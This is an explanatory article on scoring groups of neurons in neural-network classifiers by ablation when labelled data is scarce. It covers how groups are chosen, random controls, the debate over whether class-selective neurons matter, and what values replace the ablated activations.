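# Scoring groups of neurons by ablation with a small labelled dataset

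## What an ablation score is and where the idea came from

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple computing units called neurons. A neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input, and it feeds into the next layer. The last layer has one output for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest output. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, slide the same small pattern of weights over the whole picture. In these networks, a neuron means one such pattern detector, which engineers also call a channel or a filter.

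A training algorithm goes through many examples with known classes and gradually adjusts the weights until most of the network's answers are right. Nobody decides what an individual neuron should do, so an engineer can read every weight and activation in the finished network and still not know which neurons it depends on to tell a 4 from a 9.

Ablation is a direct way to find out. A researcher picks a group of neurons, replaces their activations with values that do not depend on the current input (zero, for instance), leaves all the weights elsewhere as they are, and measures how much worse the classifier does. The measurement needs a labelled set: examples for which somebody has recorded the correct class. The ablation score of the group is then

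s(G) = P(f; D) − P(f without G; D)

where f is the trained network, G the group of neurons, D the labelled set, and P a measure of performance on which higher is better, such as accuracy, the share of examples that the network classifies correctly. A positive score means that the network did worse without the group. A negative score means that it did better, which happens more often than one might expect.

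Suppose the measure is accuracy and D holds 100 images. If the intact network gets 92 right and the ablated network gets 85 right, the score is 0.07. There might be 10 images that only the intact network classifies correctly and 3 that only the ablated network does. The score is the first count minus the second, divided by the total number of images. Images that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. A score of zero can therefore mean that the ablation changed no answers, or that it broke as many as it fixed.

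### The procedure on a small network

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied these steps to a very simple classifier. It read handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and had two layers, of 20 and 10 neurons, between the input and the ten outputs. They trained it on 60,000 images and measured a baseline accuracy of 94.6% on 10,000 others. Then they switched off one neuron by setting all its incoming weights to zero, which fixed its activation at zero because the network had no bias terms. They ran the same 10,000 images again and calculated the change in accuracy.

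The scores varied widely. Removing neuron 12 of the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing neuron 6 lowered it by 1.4. The overall scores also hid large differences between digits. Removing neuron 12 lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, but by less than 10 on several others. Neuron 19 had an overall score of only 11.6 points, and most of the damage fell on the digit 1. Removing neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. Meyes and colleagues suspected a trade-off in training, in which the network misclassifies a few digits in order to classify many more correctly.

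This setting had only 30 neurons to test and roughly a thousand test images per class. A researcher with many thousands of neurons and 200 labelled examples follows the same four steps, but the result is much less reliable.

The reason is that the researcher seldom cares about the examples in D for their own sake. The quantity of interest is the population score, the difference that the group makes over all the inputs on which the classifier is supposed to work:

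S(G) = P(f; population) − P(f without G; population)

For accuracy, each term is the probability that the network correctly classifies an input drawn at random from that population. The score s(G) computed on D is an estimate of S(G). If D is small, the score depends heavily on which examples happened to be drawn. If D comes from one hospital but the classifier will run in fifty, more examples from that hospital will not correct the resulting error. Ablating the same group and rerunning the same examples usually gives exactly the same score, but this repeatability is not evidence that the score is accurate for the population.

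### From brain lesions to networks

The logic is much older than neural networks. In the early nineteenth century, the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of living animals and observed which abilities they lost. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that the animals lost coordination and balance when he removed the cerebellum. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* reports that Gall, an older contemporary, objected that nobody can cut out one part without affecting its neighbours, and that losing a function after an ablation does not show that the missing part alone was responsible for it.

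Clinicians used the same inference on patients harmed by disease or injury. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke connected particular language deficits with particular sites of damage. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and her colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed much of his medial temporal lobes, including the hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes the common pattern as inferring a function from a dysfunction. This approach is attractive because a lesion can give causal evidence that performance suffers without a region, whereas a scan can show that the region is active during a task.

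Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) write in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* that if a lesion of structure X impairs process Y, then damage to X is sufficient to impair Y but may not be necessary. Amnesia, for example, can also follow from lesions outside the hippocampus.

Artificial networks avoid most of the practical problems of lesion studies. In human patients, as *Methods matter* points out, researchers control neither where a lesion falls nor how large it is. *Structure–function relationships across scales* adds that a lesion may span several functional regions, and that often nobody tested the patient beforehand. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) notes that silencing a single neuron is technically hard even in animals, whereas in an artificial network researchers can silence any neuron and record how all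 the others respond. They can then restore it and repeat the process with the next. Gall's first complaint therefore doesn't apply to artificial networks, because the ablation is exact, but his second still does, because a neuron can be indispensable to a task in which a hundred others have an equal part.

Researchers still compare ablation to brain damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) traces the comparison to Hinton and Shallice, who in 1991 damaged a small network and obtained reading errors like those of deep dyslexia. Roll and colleagues set portions of the weights to zero in five language models of about a billion weights each, then had another language model check the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They lesioned weight matrices rather than groups of neurons, though the inference is of the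 same kind. All the symptoms they looked for appeared, but mostly in different combinations from those seen in human patients. That is a reason to use neuroscience's method without assuming that its findings apply to language models. Removing a part can also put a model into states that never occurred in training, so Roll and colleagues call the result "a controlled stress test of model behavior" rather than evidence of the part's normal function.

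### Mozer and Smolensky's relevance

In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, gave the idea the form it still has. They wanted to know how well a network does with a given unit, their word for a neuron, and how well without it, and they defined the relevance of unit i as

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the network's error on the training set. Error goes up when performance goes down, so the subtraction runs the other way round and a positive value still means that the unit was useful. With P = −E, a group of one neuron and the training set as D, this is exactly the ablation score. The training set is a questionable choice if one cares about new inputs, since a neuron that merely helps to memorise the training examples will look useful there. Meyes and colleagues used images that had played no part in training.

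Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons not to judge a neuron's importance by its weights. A neuron with large outgoing weights may still have little influence, because its effects cancel further on or because the neurons that receive them are already near the limit of their range. Its activation may also hardly vary, in which case a constant could replace it. They showed the difference between weights and relevance on a toy problem with four inputs, where input A matched the correct output perfectly and B and C matched it only partly. The trained weights followed the correlations, at 3.15 for A, 1.23 for B and 0.83 for C. The relevance was 5.36 for A and close to zero for the rest, which is right, since A alone is enough to solve the problem.

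In a second toy problem, a network with four binary inputs had to switch its output on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule), and also when all four inputs were off (the exception). Training produced one hidden neuron for the rule and another for the exception. Over 100 repetitions, the rule neuron had an average estimated relevance of 1.49 and the exception neuron 0.17, though this order depended on the error measure. Mozer and Smolensky were satisfied with the ranking, because the exception accounts for only one of the 16 possible inputs and a network without the exception neuron still gets the other 15 right. But the network needs that neuron to get the remaining input right. The neuron's score is low because the case is rare, and it would be about zero on a labelled set that lacked the case.

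Scoring every neuron by ablation requires running the network on the whole dataset again for each one, so n neurons and p examples take n × p runs. For 10,000 neurons and 2,000 examples, that is 20 million runs. To avoid this, Mozer and Smolensky estimated each neuron's relevance from a derivative of the error instead of ablating neurons one by one.

### Ablation studies that retrain

Most people in machine learning will know the word "ablation" in another sense. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition to mean removing a component from an engineered system to see what it contributed. In today's research papers, an "ablation study" usually means dropping or changing one ingredient of a method, training a new model and comparing the results. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected 230 such ablations from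 83 papers, of which 59% modified a component and 41% removed one. Nearly half of the submissions from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, drew at least one review that mentioned ablations.

An ablation score measures the effect of removing a group of neurons before the network has a chance to adjust, and retraining can change the result greatly. Meyes and colleagues ablated filters in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, and then trained the damaged network further. A single round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80% of the filters in one layer gone. So a high score means that this network, with these weights, relies on the group. It does not mean that the task requires such a group, or that a network trained without it would do worse. Mozer and Smolensky used both ablation and retraining. They measured relevance without retraining,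 removed the least relevant neuron, and retrained the network before choosing the next.

### What people use the scores for

One use of ablation scores is to pick out high-scoring neurons for close study, since a network has far too many to study them all. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) describes a network that repeats words. The researchers ablated each hidden neuron in turn and reran the model on a test set of real and invented words. Ablating neuron 49 raised the error rate to 80% for both kinds. The score didn't show why, but by examining the errors in detail, the researchers found that without this neuron the model broke off words too early.

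Pruning removes the lowest-scoring neurons first, to make a network smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Meyes and colleagues named 4 of the 20 neurons in their first layer as candidates for removal. Mozer and Smolensky trimmed a network from seven inputs to two, and the remaining pair was sufficient in all 100 runs. Random removal would leave a sufficient pair 9.5% of the time. A misleadingly low score does more harm in pruning than in a search for neurons to study, because pruning deletes the neuron that handles the exception along with the neurons that do nothing.

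The scores may also help to repair a model. If accuracy on a class rises when a group is switched off, the group may be contributing to the errors on that class. In an example from Meyes and colleagues, switching off neuron 3 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points, too large a loss to be worthwhile. They wondered whether ablating selected single connections could raise a network's performance above the level it reached in training, without such harm.

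### Why the labelled set is often small

A large labelled set would be useful for all of these purposes, but often there is none. Sometimes the labels need an expert. Roll and colleagues relied on automatic scoring in their lesion study, which produced 112,426 outputs; an earlier check of that scoring against human experts covered 561 texts. In other cases, each test item is deliberately chosen for a purpose. The main analyses of Roll and colleagues use 20 fixed prompts, which together cover connected text, word comprehension, sentence comprehension and repetition.

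Even a large dataset can have too few labelled examples of a rare class. If one input in a hundred belongs to the class of interest, a random sample of 1,000 labelled examples will contain about ten from that class. The class score, which is the ablation score for a single class, is then computed from only those ten. Balanced benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. Meyes and colleagues tested VGG-19 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories but only 50 validation images per category, so one image changes a class score by two percentage points.

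## How the groups are chosen

Removing one neuron rarely changes accuracy enough to detect with a few hundred labelled examples. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off a neuron that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%. On 200 labelled photographs, a drop of that size would mean about 0.4 fewer correct classifications on average.

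Removing neurons in groups can make the effect large enough to measure, but researchers need a rule for choosing the groups. They can't test every combination, because a single layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ different groups of ten. Some rules use labelled examples, which are then no longer available for scoring.

### Grouping by response to a class

An obvious rule is to put together the neurons that respond most strongly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

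selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that is active for only one class.

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, used a different measure, entropy, for a model that processes sound. For each neuron they calculated the share of clips in each class that gave it a positive activation. They rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and took their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero if the neuron is active for a single class and highest if it is equally active for all classes. Neurons that almost never fire can also have low entropy, so they first discarded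 the least active 5% of neurons. They then kept the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy, and from these took the neurons most often active for the class in question.

Both measures average over the examples in a class, so they need labels. If the labelled set has ten examples of a rare class, the choice of neurons for that class depends on those ten. The ablation score should come from different examples, because the neurons will look more important on the examples used to choose them.

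Researchers can also build a group one neuron at a time, based on how much each removal lowers accuracy. Zhou and colleagues removed the neuron whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class, then repeated this with the remaining neurons. On average across classes, removing five neurons lowered accuracy on the given class by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing a random sequence of neurons made a negligible difference. This greedy search finds damaging groups quickly, but it needs more labels than the other rules because every step compares all the remaining candidates on labelled examples.

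### Clustering by weights or activations

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, formed groups without labels. They treated the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each pair of related neurons has a link with a strength. In one version, which uses no data, the strength was the absolute value of the weight connecting the two neurons. For convolutional layers, where a small grid of weights connects each pair, they summed the absolute values in the grid.

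In the other version, the strength was the squared Spearman correlation between the two neurons' activations. Spearman correlation measures how well the orders obtained by ranking the inputs by each neuron's activation agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Computing it requires a set of inputs but not their class labels. Neither version distinguishes positive links from negative ones, so two neurons with opposite behaviour can be in the same group.

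They then divided the graph by spectral clustering, which looks for clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them. The quantity to minimise is the normalised cut,

n-cut = ½ Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links leaving cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of all the links of its neurons, added up neuron by neuron. Dividing by the volume discourages the algorithm from simply cutting off one weakly connected neuron. Finding the exact minimum is computationally infeasible for graphs of this size, so the algorithm solves an easier version. It computes k eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, uses them to give every neuron k coordinates, and sorts neurons with similar coordinates into k clusters. Hod and colleagues set k to 16 for small and medium networks and 32 for large ones.

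When a cluster spanned several layers, they split it into groups that each lay within a single layer. They also tried clustering each layer separately. With two kinds of link and two scopes (the whole network or one layer), they had four ways of grouping each network, and found no clear difference between them in how often the groups turned out to be important. This is useful for somebody with 200 labelled examples, because clustering on the weights leaves all 200 for scoring.

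### Grouping by concept

Neurons may also belong together because they detect the same thing, such as petals or a wheel. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) forms such groups automatically. It takes images that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into patches of various sizes, and defines a neuron's concept as the 50 patches that activate it most.

The method begins at the output for the class and works backwards through the layers. For each neuron, it looks for a small set of "core" neurons in the layer before, 16 by default, whose removal would change the neuron's top patches the most. Testing every set would take too long, so Cao and colleagues estimate each candidate's influence from gradients. They then cluster each core neuron's patches by similarity, and put two neurons in the same group if a cluster from one is similar to a cluster from the other. A neuron that responds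 to several unrelated things, as many do, can therefore join more than one group.

NeurFlow selects images using the network's own predictions, so it needs neither a list of concepts nor correct class labels. Other measures of what a neuron detects need far more annotation than an ordinary labelled dataset provides. For example, Zhou and colleagues used one that compares a neuron's activations with hand-marked image regions covering 1,198 visual concepts.

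Cao and colleagues tested the core neurons on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, using 50 randomly chosen classes. Masking the core neurons lowered accuracy more than masking the same number of random neurons. The gap was widest at a late layer of GoogLeNet, where masking the core neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero while masking random neurons barely affected it.

They also looked at pictures that ResNet50 wrongly labelled as bees. The network responded strongly to pink petals and green backgrounds in these pictures. Masking the groups for these concepts stopped it from predicting "bee", while masking random neurons had little effect.

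### Why a group needs random controls

If removing a cluster of 20 neurons lowers accuracy by seven points, the cluster may be important, or removing any 20 neurons from that layer might lower accuracy as much. The only way to tell is to remove other sets of 20 from the same layer and compare the drops in accuracy.

These random control groups should be the same size as the group being scored, since removing more neurons generally does more harm, though not in proportion to the number removed. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. These networks lost very little training accuracy until the share of ablated neurons exceeded the share dropped in training. In such a network, a small group may score near zero simply because it is small.

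The controls should also come from the same layer as the group. In all three networks that Morcos and colleagues examined, ablations in early layers did more damage than ablations in later ones. A group from an early layer would therefore look important compared with controls drawn from the whole network, regardless of how the group was chosen.

The controls also need to come from the same network as the group being scored, because networks differ in how well they withstand random ablation. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy much faster under random ablation than networks trained on true labels. Even among 200 networks with the same design and the same correctly labelled training data, the five that did best on new images withstood random ablation better than the five that did worst.

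The comparison tests different things depending on which pool the controls come from. Cao and colleagues drew theirs from neurons in general, so their result shows that the core neurons matter more than most, but not that sorting them by concept adds anything. Testing that would require comparing each concept group with random sets of core neurons.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence from a single group can be. With 19 controls, a group that is no different from them still has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the most damage when ablated. That is weak evidence on its own, but a network with many groups gives many results, and Hod and colleagues based their analysis on all of them.

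### What clustering found

Hod and colleagues ran the ablations on five kinds of network: two small ones for handwritten digits, a medium-sized one for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), and two large ones for ImageNet (VGG-16 and ResNet18). They ablated every group that had more than one neuron and was smaller than its layer, and recorded the loss of accuracy on a test set. For each group, they did the same with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

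They summarised the comparison in two ways. The Fisher statistic uses only ranks. Each group has a percentile p among its controls, with a low value if it did more damage than nearly all of them, and the statistic is

F = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

over the n groups in a network. If the clusters were no different from random groups, every rank would be equally likely and F would average 0.98. The logarithm gives most weight to very low percentiles, so a few groups that beat all their controls can raise F a good deal. Multiplying F by 2n gives a number with a known distribution (chi-squared with 2n degrees of freedom), from which they calculated a p-value. They trained five copies of each of the smaller networks, combined the results, and corrected for the number of tests.

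The effect measure uses the size of the damage. It is the average over groups of

2x / (x + μ)

where x is the accuracy lost by removing the group and μ is the mean loss for its 19 controls. A value of 1 means that the typical cluster did as much damage as a random group, and a value of 1.05 means roughly 10% more.

Hod and colleagues also examined whether the damage was concentrated in particular classes. They calculated the class range, which is the largest loss of accuracy on any class minus the smallest, and compared it with the controls in the same two ways. The table gives their results for groups formed by clustering the whole network on its weights.

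| Network | Accuracy loss: Fisher statistic | Accuracy loss: effect measure | Class range: Fisher statistic | Class range: effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

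Five networks and four clustering methods gave 20 combinations. The Fisher statistic for accuracy loss was above 0.98 in all 20, and Hod and colleagues describe these values as high and statistically significant. The effect measure was above 1 in only seven. Clusters were important unusually often, but in most combinations the typical cluster did less damage than a random group.

Both can be true if the clusters are very unequal. For example, a network might have ten clusters, three of which do twice the average damage of their 19 controls and outrank all of them, while the other seven do half the average damage and rank near the 78th percentile. The Fisher statistic is then 1.29, well above 0.98, because the three top ranks dominate it. The effect measure is 0.87, because the weak clusters outnumber the strong ones. Both values are close to the results for the convolutional digit network.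 A clustering method that produced such groups would be useful for finding the three important clusters but not for understanding the other seven.

The effect measure also understates very damaging clusters, since it cannot exceed 2. A cluster that does ten times the damage of its controls contributes 1.82, and a cluster that does no damage contributes 0. If half the clusters were of each kind, the measure would be 0.91, even though the clusters did on average five times as much damage as the controls. An effect measure below 1 therefore describes the typical cluster, and the clusters' total damage could still be larger than that of random groups.

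The clusters were seldom specific to a class. Their class range was significantly wider than that of random groups in almost no condition, and its effect measure was below 1 in all 20 combinations. This could be partly because when ablating a group does little damage overall, the damage can't differ much between classes. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in VGG-16 ablating the clusters did more damage on average than ablating their controls, and the class range was still narrower.

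The neurons in a cluster did seem to respond to similar inputs. Hod and colleagues generated images designed to excite all the neurons in a group at once. For most networks and clustering methods, they could excite real clusters more strongly than random groups, but the networks were usually no more confident in assigning these images to a single class. They also trained networks to add two digits printed side by side and give the last digit of the sum. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the picture. Reading the left-hand digit is part of that task, although no class corresponds to it.

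Hod and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the clusters were just sets of near-duplicate neurons, whose joint removal does harm because no copy remains. First, clustering on correlated activations should be better at finding duplicates than clustering on weights, yet its groups were not reliably more important. Second, they trained versions of the CIFAR-10 network without dropout or a penalty on large weights, both of which encourage redundancy, and the effect measures rose instead of falling, from between 0.68 and 0.96 to between 0.99 and 1.05. They recommend using the method to screen for groups worth studying, since it does not identify what a group does.

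### Are selective neurons more important?

Grouping by selectivity assumes that the neurons that respond most selectively to a class are the ones the network uses to recognise it. Morcos and colleagues tested this on single neurons. They computed each neuron's selectivity index, set its activation to zero, and measured how much the network's loss (the error that training reduces) increased on the test set.

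In a small network for handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. Many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Highly selective neurons were no more important in a 50-layer ImageNet network either. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information, which also gives credit to neurons that carry information about several classes, gave similar results. Morcos and Barrett (2018) write in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons whose activity makes no obvious sense.

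Zhou and colleagues agreed about overall accuracy but objected that it hides large losses on individual classes. When they removed a neuron that responds to beds, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on photographs of youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. When they removed one that responds to waterfalls, accuracy on waterfalls fell by 50 points. These losses barely change an average over 365 classes. The more selective a neuron was, the more its removal tended to reduce accuracy on the class it affected most.

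The largest of 365 class losses will be sizeable by chance alone, especially with only 200 test images per class. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's activations at random, so that each new direction mixed many neurons, and removed those directions one by one. The largest class losses were smaller than those from removing real neurons. They also trained a simple classifier on neurons from three networks to predict which class a neuron's removal would hurt most, and tested it on neurons from two others. Using selectivity alone, it was right for 38% of neurons, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

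Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, moved from single neurons to groups. They used an older image classifier called AlexNet and 2,500 ImageNet images, 50 from each of 50 classes. For each class and each layer, they measured every neuron's selectivity, the difference between its average activation on the class and on other classes, and its magnitude, its average activation on all images. They divided the neurons into four equal parts by selectivity, then divided each part into four equal groups by magnitude. This gave 16 groups of equal size in each layer, so each group could be compared with 15 others.

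Each group was tested in two ways. The first test measured how well a linear probe, a simple classifier, could predict the class from that group's activations alone. The second measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers when the group's activations were set to zero.

The two tests picked out different neurons. The probes worked best on groups that were strongly selective for or against the class, including neurons that respond to everything except the class. Removing neurons of that last kind had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. Large damage came mainly from removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active. In one layer, removing that group lowered the rank of the correct answer "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. "Junco", a kind of bird, fell by no more than 60 places in any layer.

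A group can be informative and still be harmless to remove. For example, a neuron that is inactive for juncos and active for everything else is very useful to a probe for detecting juncos. But its activation on pictures of juncos is already near zero, so setting it to zero changes very little. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on images of the class in question, so their scores would not have shown harm to other classes.

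When the experiment was repeated on three more networks with eight classes, ablating the most selective and active group again did the most damage in each, though other groups also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a group, and selectivity alone is a poor rule for choosing one.

### Later evidence and possible explanations

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, compared ablating class-selective neurons with ablating random ones in ResNet-50 at many points during training. The network has four successive modules of several layers each. Within a module, they removed neurons progressively, either from most to least selective or in random order, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell.

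Throughout training, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones in the three earlier modules, but less in the last module. Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch (the first pass through the training data). It then fell back within a few epochs in the earlier modules but stayed high in the last. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons in the earlier modules of a trained network are mostly left over from the beginning of training.

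Training experiments support this. Meta AI (2020) describes adding a selectivity term to the training objective, which lets researchers encourage or discourage selectivity and see how well the network learns. Ranadive and colleagues used this method and found that suppressing selectivity from the start impaired learning, but suppressing it from the fifth epoch on made no substantial difference.

Kawamura and colleagues got a more favourable result for selective neurons in their audio study. Their model was trained on unlabelled recordings and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. Using CREMA-D, a dataset of actors speaking with different emotions, they found 22 neurons specific to both anger and happiness. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. Removing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects.

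A second test, on the music collection GTZAN, is harder to interpret. Kawamura and colleagues removed 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz. They report no loss on those genres, which the intact model had classified perfectly. Accuracy improved on country and pop, while random ablation changed nothing. The chosen neurons clearly had more influence than random ones, but their reported effect was to lower the intact model's accuracy on other genres.

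Kawamura and colleagues do not say how many test clips per class these results are based on. GTZAN has 1,000 clips in ten genres, or 100 per genre before the split into training and test data. *Masked Modeling Duo* (2024), which introduced the model, describes an evaluation that trains a new output layer on part of each dataset and leaves faulty clips out of GTZAN. The number of test clips per genre must therefore be well below 100, so each clip counts for more than one percentage point. CREMA-D has 7,438 clips and six emotions, or about 1,240 clips per emotion before the split, so its result is more trustworthy. Kawamura and colleagues do not mention repeating the random draws or say whether the random neurons came from the same layers as the selective ones.

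Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree. Morcos and colleagues measured total damage, while Zhou, Hayne and Kawamura and their colleagues measured damage to particular classes, where a specialised neuron is most likely to show an effect. Depth also matters, since the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found came mostly from early layers, and Ranadive and colleagues found that selective neurons mattered more only in the last module.

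The definition of selectivity probably also contributes. Morcos et al. and Ranadive et al. measured it with a ratio, so a neuron that averages 0.02 on one class and zero on all others gets the maximum value of 1. Removing such a neuron can hardly change anything. Hayne et al. separated selectivity from activity and found that ablation did large damage mainly where both were high. The filter in the audio study similarly keeps neurons that are both specific to a class and often active for it.

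This last explanation is a problem for the random controls, because setting a very active neuron to zero changes its activation more. Ablating a group of active neurons may therefore do more damage than ablating a random group, whether or not the active group is selective. Controls matched for average activation, as well as size and layer, would separate the effect of selectivity from that of activity. The grid of Hayne and colleagues comes closest to this, because it contains groups that are about equally active but differ in selectivity. In AlexNet and VGG16, ablating highly active groups that weren't selective for the class did little damage, but in MobileNetV2 the highly active groups were consistently important.

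## What to put in place of the ablated activations

Zero is only one of the values that can replace an activation, and the choice can decide the score. Take a classifier with two neurons, a₁ and a₂, which picks class A when

2a₁ + a₂ − 6 > 0

and class B otherwise. Neuron a₁ is always 3. Neuron a₂ is +1 on inputs of class A and −1 on inputs of class B. The left-hand side is therefore +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the classifier is always right.

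On a balanced labelled set, setting a₁ to zero cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, because the left-hand side becomes −5 or −7 and the classifier picks B every time. Setting a₂ to zero also cuts accuracy to 50%. Both neurons therefore get a score of 0.5, even though a₁ has the same value for every input and so carries no information about the class.

Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean distinguishes a₁ from a₂. The mean of a₁ is 3, so the replacement changes nothing and a₁ scores 0. The mean of a₂ is 0, so its score is still 0.5.

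*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models trained to reason, gives the general form of this difference. An activation is the sum of an average and a deviation that depends on the input, a(x) = μ + δ(x). Mean ablation removes only δ(x), while zero ablation also removes μ. The classifier depends on the constant 3 from a₁, so the zero-ablation score of a₁ isn't wrong, but it is misleading if the goal is to find which neurons distinguish the classes.

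### Six replacements

In the table, a(x) is the group's activations on input x, and the reference inputs are the inputs the researcher uses to calculate the replacement.

| Method | Replacement for a(x) | Question it answers | Data needed for the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How does the network do if the group outputs nothing? | None |
| Mean | (1/m) Σ a(xⱼ), over m reference inputs | How does it do if the group stops varying with the input? | Unlabelled inputs |
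| Resampling | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random | How does it do if the group responds to some other input? | Unlabelled inputs |
| Counterfactual | a(x*), with x* a matched version of x | How much does it rely on the group for the feature that differs between x and x*? | A matched input for every example |
| Optimal | The constant c that gives the lowest average loss | How well can it do with the group stuck at one value? | Unlabelled inputs, and a search for c |
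| Noise | a(x) + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution | How sensitive is it to a disturbance of size σ? | None, or unlabelled inputs to set σ |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a method a total ablation if the replacement is independent of the current input. Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation all qualify. Adding noise does not, because the original activation is still present. Counterfactual replacement doesn't either, because x* shares most of its content with x. If x is a photograph of a bee on a flower, x* might be the same photograph with the bee painted out, and the group's activations on it would still carry information about the flower. Li and Janson also point out that someone has to devise a suitable x* for each new task, and that some tasks may not have one.

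Resampling and noise are random, so two runs on the same labelled set can give different scores. Averaging over several draws for each example reduces this variation. This requires more computation but no extra labels.

### The replacement needs no labels

Somebody with 200 labelled examples can calculate the mean activations on many thousands of unlabelled ones. This is worth doing because the typical error of a mean is the neuron's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent inputs. With 100 inputs, the error is a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 20,000, the number Li and Janson used, it is less than a hundredth.

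A very small reference set can also leave information about the original input in the replacement activations. Li and Janson wanted a separate mean for each word position, but their dataset had sentences of different lengths, and only the longest reached the last positions. A mean over one sentence is that sentence's own activation, so the replacement would have kept the information it was supposed to remove. They pooled the late positions to avoid this.

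The reference inputs also need the right mix of classes. Suppose a researcher computes the class score of a₂ for class A by replacing a₂ with its mean over class A examples only. That mean is +1, so the replacement changes nothing, and the only neuron that distinguishes the classes scores zero. With the mean over a balanced set, which is 0, the classifier always picks B and accuracy on class A falls from 100% to 0%. If 51% of the reference inputs belonged to class A, the mean would be 0.02, the classifier would always pick A, and only class B would lose accuracy. The overall score on a balanced labelled set would be 0.5 whether the mean was 0 or 0.02.

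### States the network never meets in normal use

In normal use, the left-hand side of the a₁/a₂ classifier is always +1 or −1. Setting a₁ to zero makes it −5 or −7. In a deeper network, such values would pass into further layers trained on quite different inputs, and nobody could predict from those layers' normal behaviour what they would do. This is the off-distribution problem, where part of the measured damage may come from how unusual the replacement is and not from the loss of the group's information.

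Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the replacement activations, which can make the network treat the input as a different one, or can be inconsistent with the other neurons' activations and produce a state that never occurred in training.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart and gives the right class a probability of 1. Without the component's information, a sensible answer would be 50% for each class, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite, even though the inserted activation is a normal one.

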